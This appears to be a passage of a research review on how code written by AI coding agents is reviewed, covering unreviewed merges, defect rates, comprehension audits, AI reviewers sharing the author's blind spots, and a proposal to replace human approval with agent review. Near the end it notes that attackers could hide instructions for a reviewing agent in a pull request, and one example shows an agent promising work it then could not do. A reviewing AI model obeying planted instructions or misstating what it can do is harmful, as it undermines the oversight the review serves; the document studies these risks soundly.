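where *X* is the amount of code coming in, *H* is human effort, and *Y* is the output. Start with both at 1, so that the output is 1 as well. If the code doubles and human effort stays the same, the output rises by 21%. If the code becomes unlimited, the output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are just an example, but any weights lead to a ceiling, and most of the possible gain comes from the first doubling. A team that is already short of reviewers would gain more from a little extra review time than from a much faster agent.

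The blog post *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a commentary on the paper with the same title, objects that economists are imposing a production hierarchy on the messy, non-linear work of software engineering. It suggests using Amdahl's law instead, a rule from computing under which speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part takes. For example, if writing code takes 40% of the time needed to ship a feature, even an instant coding agent would leave the other 60%, so the team could ship at most 1.67 times as fast.

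Either way, the table gives only limited support to the claim that human review holds software back. The steepest drop, from 17.3 to 2.5, occurs between lines of code and pull requests, before review begins. Some of the extra lines may be experiments that the developer threw away, and others may be verbose code that does the same job as a shorter version. To the extent that these lines end up in pull requests, the pull requests have become much longer, and reviewers have more to read than the number of pull requests suggests.

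The later drop, from 2.5 to 1.3, covers every step between submitting a change and releasing a new version, and review is only one of them. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a project that publishes a new version every month will still publish twelve a year if each contains three times as many improvements. Demirer and colleagues could infer quality only from ratings and downloads, and they had little data on the private software that companies write for their own use.

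The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces studied and changed little in the fourth. Total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may have had trouble finding them, and faster code review would not have fixed either problem.

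## How much code ships unread, and what does that cost?

The company that set out to double its output ended up with about nine times as many pull requests that no person had reviewed. The amount of unread code may have grown by a different factor. A change is unread if a team merges it although no person has read its code closely enough to explain it, and GitHub records actions such as commenting, approving and merging, but not reading.

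The share of changes without a recorded review can be higher or lower than the share that nobody read. A developer may study a diff in the agent's own window, find nothing wrong, and merge the pull request without writing anything, so GitHub shows no review. GitHub also shows an approval when someone approves 600 lines after ten seconds.

Estimates of how often people review agents' pull requests depend heavily on how researchers count those with no comments. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found visible human participation in 16% of the agents' pull requests in the AIDev dataset. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) uses closed pull requests from the more popular projects in the same dataset and classifies 89% of them as human-reviewed. The second study probably kept pull requests with no comments and assumed that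 a person had decided to merge or close them.

### The 61% with no recorded review

Duma and colleagues examined the 33,596 agent pull requests in the detailed part of AIDev, which ends in July 2025. They then compared agents' and people's pull requests in the repositories that had both. The percentages below follow from the counts in their main table. (Their text gives a higher share for reviews by people and AI together, which doesn't match those counts.)

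| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests, all repositories | Agents' pull requests, shared repositories | People's pull requests, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By people and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only by people | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Number of pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of human-written ones. Agents' changes were slightly more likely to get at least some review. The main difference is that people more often reviewed human-written changes without AI taking part.

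The high overall figure comes mostly from the other repositories, which had no human-written pull requests in the sample. They contain 23,980 of the agents' pull requests, and 74% of those had no recorded review. Many of these repositories may have only one developer and nobody else to review the code, but Duma and colleagues didn't test this.

A person's comment on a pull request also doesn't always mean that they evaluated the code. In the shared repositories, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. Most of the other comments fall into a category that includes detailed criticism but also "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

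However, Duma and colleagues couldn't tell silent approvals from no review, so they counted both as no review. This probably doesn't explain much of the 61%, because *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* includes formal reviews in its count and still finds almost the same share without a review or comment.

### How many of these changes did projects merge?

An unreviewed pull request does little harm unless someone merges it. Duma and colleagues don't report merges, but *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) counts 24,014 merged pull requests among the same 33,596. Only 12,975 of the 33,596 had any recorded review, so even if projects merged all of those, they merged at least 11,039 without a recorded review. People visibly took part in only 5,350, so at least 18,664 merged pull requests (78%) had no visible human participation.

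The number of pull requests merged with no review is probably well above the minimum. In a sample of 3,109 pull requests, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI tools and 68% of those reviewed only by people. If the 45% rate held for all AI-only reviews and the 68% rate for all reviews that included a person, projects would have merged about 16,900 pull requests with no recorded review, or 70% of all merges.

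At least 78% of the merged pull requests had no visible human review, but the share that nobody read could be much lower. Three quarters of the merged pull requests came from Codex, whose users may have read the diff before the pull request was created.

Code written by people also ships without independent approval. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in five repositories with the same maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the human-written ones. Of the pull requests without such approval, projects merged 61% of the human-written ones and 12% of the agents'. These figures imply that about 36% of merged human-written changes had no independent approval, compared with 19% of merged agent changes. In one repository, authors merged 136 of the 145 human-written pull requests that nobody else had approved.

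Nearly all of the agents' pull requests in that comparison came from Devin's bot account. Maintainers may treat a Codex pull request, which carries a developer's name, more like a human one.

Newer data suggest that the AIDev figures describe an early phase. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to close to the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, in early 2026. Their measure counts a pull request as reviewed even if the only reviewer was the developer who invoked the agent, and most of the improvement came from more pull requests getting some review rather than from more people taking part. In the average project, a second person took part in about 25% of agents' pull requests, compared with 48% of human-written ones.

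### Review in AI projects from 2024 to 2026

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines code review in open-source AI projects, using data from 2,135 repositories. These belong to 224 organizations, including AI developers and larger companies with prominent AI projects. The paper compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

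The review rate in the table is the share of merged pull requests that a person other than the author formally reviewed within eight weeks. The comment rate covers only the reviewed pull requests and counts people's comments on specific lines.

| Type of pull request | Review rate, early 2024 | Review rate, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
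| No detected AI use | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| From high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

For ordinary accounts, the share of changes with a human review hardly moved, but the comments became much sparser. Changes without detected AI use drew 46% as many comments per line as in early 2024, and changes with detected AI use drew 36% of that early rate. Many of the changes without detected AI use probably contain AI-written code too, because Bodkin and colleagues relied on the marks that agents leave, as AIDev does.

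Bodkin and colleagues say the decline suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, and the data don't support a much stronger claim. In their counts, the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 366 lines to 603, while comments per change fell by about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.10. The rest of the decline comes from larger changes. The line counts include generated files, which reviewers have little reason to read. Automatic reviewers may also have taken over some of the minor comments that people used to make.

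Bodkin and colleagues selected the 42 high-volume accounts because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters. They didn't check whether the accounts used AI. The fall in the accounts' review rate from 49% to 20% comes largely from repositories that became active later. In repositories that were active throughout, the rate was still 44% in June 2026.

Across all three groups, about 4,000 pull requests a month were merged without human review in early 2024, and about 16,200 in June 2026. The number of active repositories more than doubled over the same period, which explains part of the increase. The unreviewed share of all merges also rose, from 24% to 32%. In June 2026, the high-volume accounts produced 15% of the merged changes but 39% of the unreviewed ones.

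### Asking people to explain the code

Review records can't show whether anyone understands a change, so Bodkin and colleagues propose asking the people responsible for it. They designed their comprehension audit for companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI. They worry that researchers at these companies will lose track of what they are building.

Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They would study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram. The meeting would last up to about 90 minutes and resemble a thesis defense. The team could use AI tools to find and display its work, but not to answer questions.

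The auditors would ask how the work is designed, how the code behaves when something fails, what the team tried, and what it found. Each important part needs someone on the team who can explain it, but no single person has to know everything. Nobody has to explain why the AI model itself behaves as it does, since the whole field has trouble with that. If the team fails the audit, the company has to hold back every release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work.

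In one of the paper's invented examples, a team has a program that runs experiments and passes the best model version on to other teams. The team lead explains the design well and says that the program ignores any experiment that stops early. When an auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in missing scores with the median of the completed experiments. The program could therefore choose a model version from an unfinished experiment, and nobody on the team knows whether it ever has. The team fails the audit, even though every pull request had a review and all the automated checks had passed.

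Auditing every change would take too long, so the auditors would take a sample. If a share *f* of the company's work would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

```
1 − (1 − f)^n
```

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A small number of audits can detect a widespread loss of understanding, but could easily miss a single dangerous gap.

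No company has tried the audit yet. A first trial with 22 audits would take an estimated 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the auditors' training and system access. Auditors might disagree about what counts as adequate understanding, and the trial would measure how often they do.

### A change too large to read

Some changes are so large that reading them line by line is impractical. Jarred Sumner's July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is an extreme case. A port translates a program into another programming language or adapts it to another system, and this one covered 535,496 lines of Zig code in 11 days.

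At 200 lines an hour, the careful pace in the older research, reading that much code takes about 2,700 hours. Finishing in 11 days would take 30 people reading eight hours a day. Even at 500 lines an hour, it would take 12 people.

When code is a port of an existing program, checks can replace much of the reading. Developers can run the same tests and inputs through the old and new versions and investigate any differences. This is harder for a new feature, which has no earlier version. Even for a port, the comparison covers only the cases somebody thought to test, and developers learn little from it about how easy the new code will be to change.

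A port may also preserve more of the team's understanding than new code of the same size. If the translation keeps the original structure, people who knew the old program will still know roughly where things are and why, so much of what Naur called their "theory" of the program can carry over. They lose more of it if the agents reorganize the program.

### Defects that reach users

The most obvious risk of shipping a change unread is that it contains a bug a reader would have caught. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, measured how often merged changes in AIDev needed repair. For each change, they looked for a bug fix in the same project that edited at least one of the same files within the next 30 days. A language model then judged whether the fix repaired a fault from that change, and a human check found that about 90% of the fixes it accepted were genuine.

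Of 4,505 agent changes, 22.9% had a later fix to one of the same files, but only 4.5% had a fix that the researchers could tie to the change itself. Studies that count every later fix to the same file could therefore overstate the number of defects several times over.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' changes with people's over a period that both groups' data covered. A verified fix was needed for 3.7% of merged agent changes and 2.3% of merged human changes. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39. So agents' changes needed repair more often, but the difference could be quite small. Agents may also have worked on different tasks, and because agents make fixes easy, their users may repair small faults that others would leave alone.

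The study cannot show whether closer review would have prevented these defects. Across all projects, agent changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. But among changes of similar size within the same project, those with ten times as much review activity, including comments, had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Difficult changes probably attract more review and also contain more mistakes, which makes any benefit from review hard to see.

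A fix within 30 days does not mean that the defect reached users, because the team may have caught it before the next release. The count also leaves out defects that took longer to find. The flat revert rate at He and colleagues' company is an even rougher measure.

Older research supports a link between review and quality. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK, in which participation in review predicted the number of defects after release. But those reviewers read code written by people, and well-reviewed parts of a program may differ from neglected ones in other ways that affect defects.

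The most alarming claims about users come from a survey of technology leaders in the United States by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring running programs. According to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, most respondents said their teams often ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line. A large majority reported at least one production failure related to AI code in the past six months, and about three in ten reported new security vulnerabilities.

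According to the survey, AI-generated code also causes nearly twice as many critical problems in production as peer-reviewed human code. If some of the AI code had no peer review, this comparison mixes the effects of authorship and review. The article gives no sample size, and the leaders described failures from memory. A company that sells monitoring also benefits if customers believe that reviewing code before release isn't enough.

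None of these sources documents a specific failure that began with an unread change and went on to affect users. There is reasonably good evidence that agents' code has more defects, but only weak evidence so far that those defects reached users because nobody read the code.

### Duplicated and needless code

Even code that works correctly can be a burden, because someone has to maintain it. Huang and colleagues found that agents' new functions resembled existing ones more than people's did, though only in one project. According to He and colleagues, their earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor linked the tool to faster development in the short term and more complex code in the long term.

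Takerngsaksiri and colleagues describe two other studies of what later happens to AI-written code. In one, 22.7% of the problems that automatic analysis found in the code were still in the latest version of the project. This suggests that many teams don't clean up afterwards, although such tools also flag trivial problems. In the other, developers changed agent-written code less often than human-written code, but a larger share of those changes were corrections. Infrequent changes could mean that the code is good, or that nobody uses it or wants to touch it.

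Other evidence suggests that the maintenance burden may be small. He et al. cite a controlled experiment in which developers extended code that others had written with AI help, and the researchers found no loss of maintainability. But the original developers had worked on the code with the AI, so they had presumably read at least some of it. To measure the effect of leaving code unread, researchers would have to compare it with carefully read code from the same agent, which none of these studies did.

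### Cognitive debt

Cognitive debt is a team's loss of understanding of its program. It is like debt because the team saves time now by not learning how the code works, and may have to spend that time later when something breaks. Agarwal and colleagues use the similar term "comprehension debt".

The best evidence that people understand less when they use AI comes from two short experiments, one by Shen and Tamkin and one by Balepur and colleagues. In both, AI users scored lower on tests of understanding. Neither experiment tested whether this matters when an agent is available to explain the code.

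The evidence on professional teams is mostly personal accounts. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". These statements show that some people at leading AI companies have stopped reading much of their code, but not how common this is. Bodkin and colleagues also chose them to support their case for audits.

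The debt could grow when an agent both makes a change and fixes it, because the team may learn nothing from either. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent product that made the change. Excluding Codex, whose commits mostly have no identifying mark, 76.4% of the fixes that agents submitted contained only agent commits. A person may still have diagnosed the fault and told the agent what to do.

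Teams may never need to understand the code if agents can always make the next repair. Their lack of understanding becomes a problem when an agent fails and people have to take over, as Bainbridge's plant operators had to when the automation broke down. A good test would be to compare how quickly teams recover from such failures when they read their agents' code and when they don't, but there seems to be no published study of this.

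### Unclear responsibility

When nobody has read a change, people can disagree about who is responsible for it. The developer who asked for it may have relied on the colleague's approval, while the colleague assumed that the developer had checked it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a review which found that coding agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for the generated code. Such terms settle responsibility between the user and the AI company, but they leave open whether the developer or the colleague is responsible.

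Legal responsibility also doesn't make people feel that the code is theirs. The same paper cites research in which developers' sense of ownership declined as the agent became more autonomous. That could affect maintenance, because in earlier studies developers who fixed their own defects and shortcuts said they did so mainly out of a sense of responsibility. But this inference combines separate studies, none of which showed that weaker ownership of agents' code leads to worse maintenance.

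Public data also doesn't show clearly who maintains the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents made most of the early fixes to their own changes, but the paper also cites a study of 508 agent-generated files in which people made 83.2% of all commits. Both can be true, since agents may fix a change soon after the merge while people do most of the later work. However, some commits that appear to be human may be unmarked work by agents.

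*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that AIDev also doesn't record whether a person asked for a pull request or the agent submitted it on its own. A team can ask whoever requested a change about its purpose, but if nobody requested it, the first person who could take responsibility may be whoever merges it.

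## Which remedies work, and should people still read the code?

Each remedy for weak review addresses a particular cause, and the evidence for most of them is indirect. For example, requiring a named owner for every change would settle who is responsible for it, but wouldn't give that person more time to read the code or make a rare defect easier to notice.

| Problem | Remedy | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
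| Too much to read | Reminders about overdue reviews | Randomized trial on code review |
| Too much to read | Predicting review effort | Test on past pull requests, with weak results |
| Too much to read | Smaller changes | Reviewers' reports, and an experiment on complexity |
| Too much to read | Sorting by risk, limits on open work | Reviewers' reports and queueing theory |
| Rare defects | Planted faults with feedback | Airport practice and laboratory searches |
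| Rare defects | Rotation, audits of approvals | Studies of attention in other jobs |
| Missing context | Stated intent, named owner | Surveys, and a small test with AI reviewers |
| Missing context | Review of the plan | One company's usage figures |

### Too much to read

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 90 of the 200 people who described new habits had found ways to limit their review load. They asked for smaller changes, required an issue before any code, or paused a review until the author met basic conditions. Asking for smaller changes has some support from the experiment in which developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

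Splitting a change can also hide a defect. Suppose an agent adds a retry loop to the billing program in one pull request and uses it for charges in another. Each looks harmless on its own, and a reviewer has to read both to see that a customer might be charged twice.

A limit on open work caps how many pull requests a developer may have waiting at once. In a steady queue, the average time a change stays open is

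```
W = N / λ
```

where *N* is the average number of open changes and *λ* is the number finished per day. If a reviewer finishes four changes a day and the team allows eight open ones, the average change stays open for at most two days. The limit doesn't create any review time, so the excess work waits before submission instead. But it gives developers a reason to stop starting agents and help with reviewing.

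Sorting by risk means spending the most reading time where a defect would do the most harm. Many reviewers already do this informally, but it is hard to tell which changes are risky. The change that removed zero-value invoices from the export was one line long and looked like a cleanup. Only someone who knew about the customer's accounting software would have marked it as risky.

Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, tried to automate part of the sorting. They trained models on AIDev to predict whether a project would merge a pull request and how much review effort it would take. The models used only what is visible when the pull request opens, such as description length and the number of changed lines.

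The best model for predicting acceptance scored barely higher than a program that always guesses "merged". Its F1 score was 0.958, where 1 is perfect, while the program would score 0.957 because projects had merged about 92% of these pull requests. The model's high score therefore doesn't show that acceptance is easier to predict than effort. Out of 1,000 pull requests, the model would have flagged only about four of the 82 that projects closed without merging. It was somewhat better at ranking. Given one merged and one unmerged pull request, it rated the merged one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

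The models of review effort explained 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% of the variation in the time to merge. Their estimates of merge time were off by 24 hours on average, which is too imprecise for planning a reviewer's day. Pansuriya and colleagues recommend using such models only as advice. A project that relied on the acceptance model would also reward the wrong thing, because the lengths of the description and title were among its most useful predictors, and an agent can write a description of any length.

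The same paper describes a remedy with better evidence, a tool called Nudge that reminds authors and reviewers about overdue pull requests. In a randomized trial across 147 repositories at Microsoft, the reminders cut the time to resolve 8,500 pull requests by 60%, compared with overdue ones that got no reminder. Some of the waiting therefore had little to do with a shortage of reviewing time. The reported result concerns speed, though, and people may read less carefully right after a reminder.

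### Making rare defects less rare

Airport screeners rarely see a real weapon, so many airports use a system called threat image projection, which inserts a prerecorded image of a threat into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag. The screener then gets a message saying whether they caught it. Screeners therefore see targets more often and get feedback they almost never get from real bags. According to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, many airports also use the system to measure how well screeners detect threats.

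In laboratory experiments, bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses of rare targets but also increased false alarms. This is more direct evidence about planted threats than their wide use, which doesn't prove that they help screeners find real threats, because real threats are too rare to measure how often screeners catch them.

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much planted faults could help reviewers catch defects. The ideal observer in the earlier example caught 17% of defects when 2% of changes were defective. If the team adds nine faulty changes for every 100 real ones, about 10% of the changes under review are defective, and the same observer catches 46%. The observer also questions 1.8% of sound changes, up from 0.2%.

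At $60 per careful reading, reading the nine extra changes costs $540. The reviewer would catch about 0.6 more real defects per 100 changes, which is worth about $5,800 if each defect costs $10,000. But real reviewers may not adjust their threshold as the theory predicts, and the planted faults have to resemble the serious ones. People who search for two kinds of target miss more of the rarer kind, so planting badly named variables probably won't help reviewers catch a bug that charges a customer twice.

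Planted faults would also measure a team's catch rate more reliably than an individual's. A reviewer who catches five out of ten might have a true catch rate anywhere between 19% and 81% (95% interval), so a manager who ranked individuals by these scores would mostly be ranking them by luck.

Rotating reviewers during a long session may help with fatigue. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center for security, cites a study in which airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. This finding supports short sessions and breaks, not changing reviewers every few months. A new reviewer would lack a long history of approvals, but defects would still be rare, and the reviewer might know less about the program.

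A team could also audit long runs of approvals by having a second person read a sample. If 5% of the approved changes contain a missed defect and the second reader finds half of them, reading 20 changes gives only a 40% chance of finding a defect. Such an audit makes more sense for changes to payment code than for a random selection of changes.

### Supplying the missing context

A stated intent gives the reviewer something to check the code against. When Rahman and colleagues asked how AI-written pull requests had changed communication, 74 of the 195 people who gave substantive answers (38%) described having to reconstruct missing intent or context. Ownership was raised by 56 people (29%), one of whom said, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output." About a quarter said that AI made little difference, or could make communication easier, when a trusted person took responsibility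 for the change and supplied enough context.

Some projects have turned these expectations into rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a check of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, which found that 118 had a policy on AI contributions. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure of AI use. Another study they cite found more disclosure and richer review discussions in projects with explicit policies, although projects that write policies may already be more careful. A form alone is easy to satisfy, since an agent can fill in the reason. A named owner is more useful if the reviewer can ask them follow-up questions.

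Reviewing the plan can prevent wasted work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently find things to change. The plan for the export would have said to leave out the zero invoices, and a reviewer who remembered the customer's phone call could have stopped it before the agent wrote any code. But a plan to "retry up to three times after a timeout" sounds fine. The reviewer would notice the risk of a double charge only if the plan covered what happens when a charge goes through but the response is late, or if they thought to ask.

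### What AI reviewers comment on, and who listens

These remedies mostly make better use of people's reading time, but an AI reviewer gives them more to read. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviewers in 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code, from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025.

More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. People often did the same, but 31% of their comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. Another 4 to 6% of people's comments shared knowledge about the project, such as an existing file that the author could follow.

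Reviewers on GitHub can suggest an exact replacement for lines of code. Projects adopted 56.5% of these suggestions from people and only 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. But AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so projects adopted about 14,500 from each group. For defects, projects adopted about 5,500 fixes suggested by AI reviewers and about 330 suggested by people. This difference overstates the AI reviewers' advantage, because people often describe a defect in words and leave the fix to the author.

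Projects didn't adopt about 73,000 of the AI suggestions. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 of these that had received a reply, and found that 28.7% were wrong and 16.4% were unnecessary. In another 24%, the developer fixed the problem differently, so the comment may still have been useful. The reasons are unknown for suggestions that nobody answered, and more than 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended after the first comment. Developers who see many wrong suggestions may start skimming the rest.

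The study also found 11.8% more rounds of discussion when people reviewed agents' code than when they reviewed human-written code. The absolute difference is small, with an average of about 1.97 comments per conversation for agents' code and 1.76 for human-written code. The count includes the agent's replies, so an agent that acknowledges every comment would raise it without any extra work for the reviewer. But some of the extra rounds wasted people's time. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and later explained that it couldn't.

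### Faster decisions, but better review?

A second study by the same group, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. The projects moved from human review to AI reviewers that only commented, and then to agents that could look up context and run tools. Compared with the period before AI reviewers, the time to a decision fell by 2.5 days per 1,000 changed lines in projects that adopted AI gradually, and by 4.5 days in projects that switched quickly to agents. It hardly changed in projects that had relied heavily on the earlier AI reviewers.

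Dividing review time by the size of the change can make review look faster than it is. If two changes each take a day to review, the one with twice as many lines counts as twice as fast, and agents often took part in reviewing larger changes. But the share of pull requests that waited more than two days also fell, so this calculation probably doesn't explain the whole speedup.

Part of it may come from people reading a summary instead of the code. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents usually posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. In one case, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project then merged the change.

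Zhong and colleagues found that quality did not improve along with speed, but their measure of quality is weak. They counted "review smells", warning signs such as an empty description, a change of more than 500 lines, or the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. After AI reviewers arrived, 69 to 76% of the pull requests that only people reviewed had at least one smell, compared with 78 to 94% in most of the groups that involved AI.

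Most of the difference comes from the sign about repeated reviewers, which an AI tool that comments on every pull request will trigger however good its comments are. More than 80% of pull requests already had a smell before AI reviewers arrived, so finding one isn't very informative. The study provides no evidence that AI involvement improved review, but it also can't show that more defects got through, because it didn't count missed defects.

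### When the same model writes and reviews

An AI reviewer helps most if it catches defects that the author missed. If a model treats a timeout as a failed charge, it may write a retry loop that could charge a customer twice, then miss the bug when it reviews the code. Of the 928 conversations in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, 94% involved an agent reviewing its own code.

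Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *m* of defects, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

```
m² + r × m × (1 − m)
```

If two reviewers each miss 40% of bugs and their misses are unrelated, both miss 16% of bugs. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 28%. If the correlation is 1, they miss the same 40%, and the second review finds no additional bugs.

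Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared using the same model for two reviews with using two different models. The test used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work that Claude had generated. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Claude together caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model together caught 56.7%.

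The second model helped, but perhaps only because it was a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model in the test, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Song is the preprint's only author and could not verify all the records of Claude's reviews. The mixed pair still missed over 40% of the errors, though newer models may catch more.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent mistakes either. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models, tested mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched about 33% of the time.

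Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested whether review produces more correct programs. They gave 116 programming contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. In a second pass, either the same model or the other one could keep the program or rewrite it, but could not run it. The table shows how many of the final programs passed all the tests.

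| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex improved its own programs considerably, so self-review can help. When Claude reviewed its own programs, it fixed three and broke three. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13. Here the reviewer's skill seems to have mattered more than whether it had written the code itself.

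Xiang and colleagues' experiment differs from ordinary code review. Contest problems come with complete specifications, and a real reviewer can run the tests. A team can also ignore a bad comment, whereas the experiment automatically replaced the original program with the reviewer's version. Still, the 13 broken programs show that a reviewer's false alarms can do damage. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that models can report errors in correct code, and that more detailed instructions may make them do so more often.

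A model might also favor its own code, but this seems to be a smaller problem. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other models judging the same pairs chose Claude's about 64% of the time. The preference almost disappeared when the researchers removed differences in surface style. A team could also remove these differences before an AI review, but this would not remove a mistaken assumption shared by the writer and the reviewer.

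### The case for ending human review

Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* that people should no longer have to review most changes. The argument rests on three premises.

Monperrus's first premise is that agents can meet every goal of code review more cheaply than people. An agent can consider a change together with the full file, the tests and the project's history, and it doesn't get tired. It can enforce conventions, search systematically for security problems, and explain any part of the code on request. As evidence that agents are capable, he notes that the best ones resolve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues.

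SWE-bench measures whether an agent can fix a known problem, not whether it can notice an unknown one in somebody else's code. The automatic check that blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test is closer to reviewing, though it judged single commands. Monperrus calls for a benchmark that compares agents with human reviewers. He concedes that without one, "claims about agent superiority or inferiority rest on proxy evidence," and his own first premise is such a claim.

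The second premise is that it's a dead end to have agents write code and people review it. Monperrus argues that human approval of agents' code becomes a formality, and that reviewers can't keep up with the volume. The evidence on volume is fairly strong, since pull requests waited longer both at the company that doubled its output and across the 700 companies. The evidence that review becomes a formality is mixed. Monperrus cites a 2015 paper, which predates coding agents. Silent approvals grew at the company that doubled its output, but reviewers at the 700 companies asked for changes more often.

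Monperrus's third premise is that human review of routine changes now costs more than it saves. He cites an estimate that developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, but he doesn't estimate how many defects people would find after an agent has reviewed the code.

An example shows why that number matters. Suppose 5% of changes have a serious defect that would cost $10,000, and a careful reading costs $60 and finds half of the defects still present. If agents have caught 80% of the defects, reading saves $50 per change, which is less than it costs. If they have caught only half, reading saves $125. But the remaining defects may be harder for people to find, and if a careful reader finds only a fifth of them, the saving drops back to $50. Monperrus could therefore be right even if agents miss many defects.

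He proposes replacing human approval with agents that check every change before it is merged. They would report on test coverage, security and style, and explain their verdict. Several independent agents, preferably based on different models, would have to agree, and they should be able to report uncertainty. A person would see a summary and step in only if the agents were uncertain or the change exceeded a set level of risk. High-risk changes, new architecture, and code for which the law requires a responsible person would still need human approval.

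The team would measure how many planted or confirmed defects the agents catch, how many problems they fix without help, and how many defects reach production. These measurements would be much more informative than an approval rate. Monperrus acknowledges that requiring agents to agree is less reassuring if they share errors. He also warns that an attacker could hide instructions for the reviewing agent in a pull request, and says that no complete defense exists.

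### Unwritten requirements, shared knowledge and responsibility

Tests and reviewing agents can check a change only against requirements they have access to. The zero-invoice change would probably pass Monperrus's whole pipeline, because nobody had written down that a customer needed those invoices. He makes an exception for "changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to," but a team has to recognize such a change before it can send it to a person. In the PRAXIS study, the agent that missed the project's rules showed no sign of doubt, so asking agents to report uncertainty might not help. Human reviewers may not know the requirement either, and it is unclear how often they prevent such mistakes.

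Monperrus accepts that review also spreads knowledge, and suggests that explanations from agents, pair programming, design discussions and mentoring could do this instead. Agents' explanations alone may not be enough. In the student experiment, participants who used an agent understood their own code less well, even though they could ask the agent about it.

Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee that knowledge of the code spreads, because people can approve changes without reading them. In the conversations that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, only 17% of people's comments on agents' code were attempts to understand it, just over half the share for human-written code. A team that wants its members to understand the program could have them study a few important changes together each week instead of skimming every change alone.

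Another objection is that someone must be responsible for the result. Monperrus replies that automated checks already block or release software without a named person responsible for each decision. This is true, but people wrote the conditions that ordinary tests check and can look them up later. An agent's approval is a judgment, and the reasons the agent gives may not be the ones that led to it.

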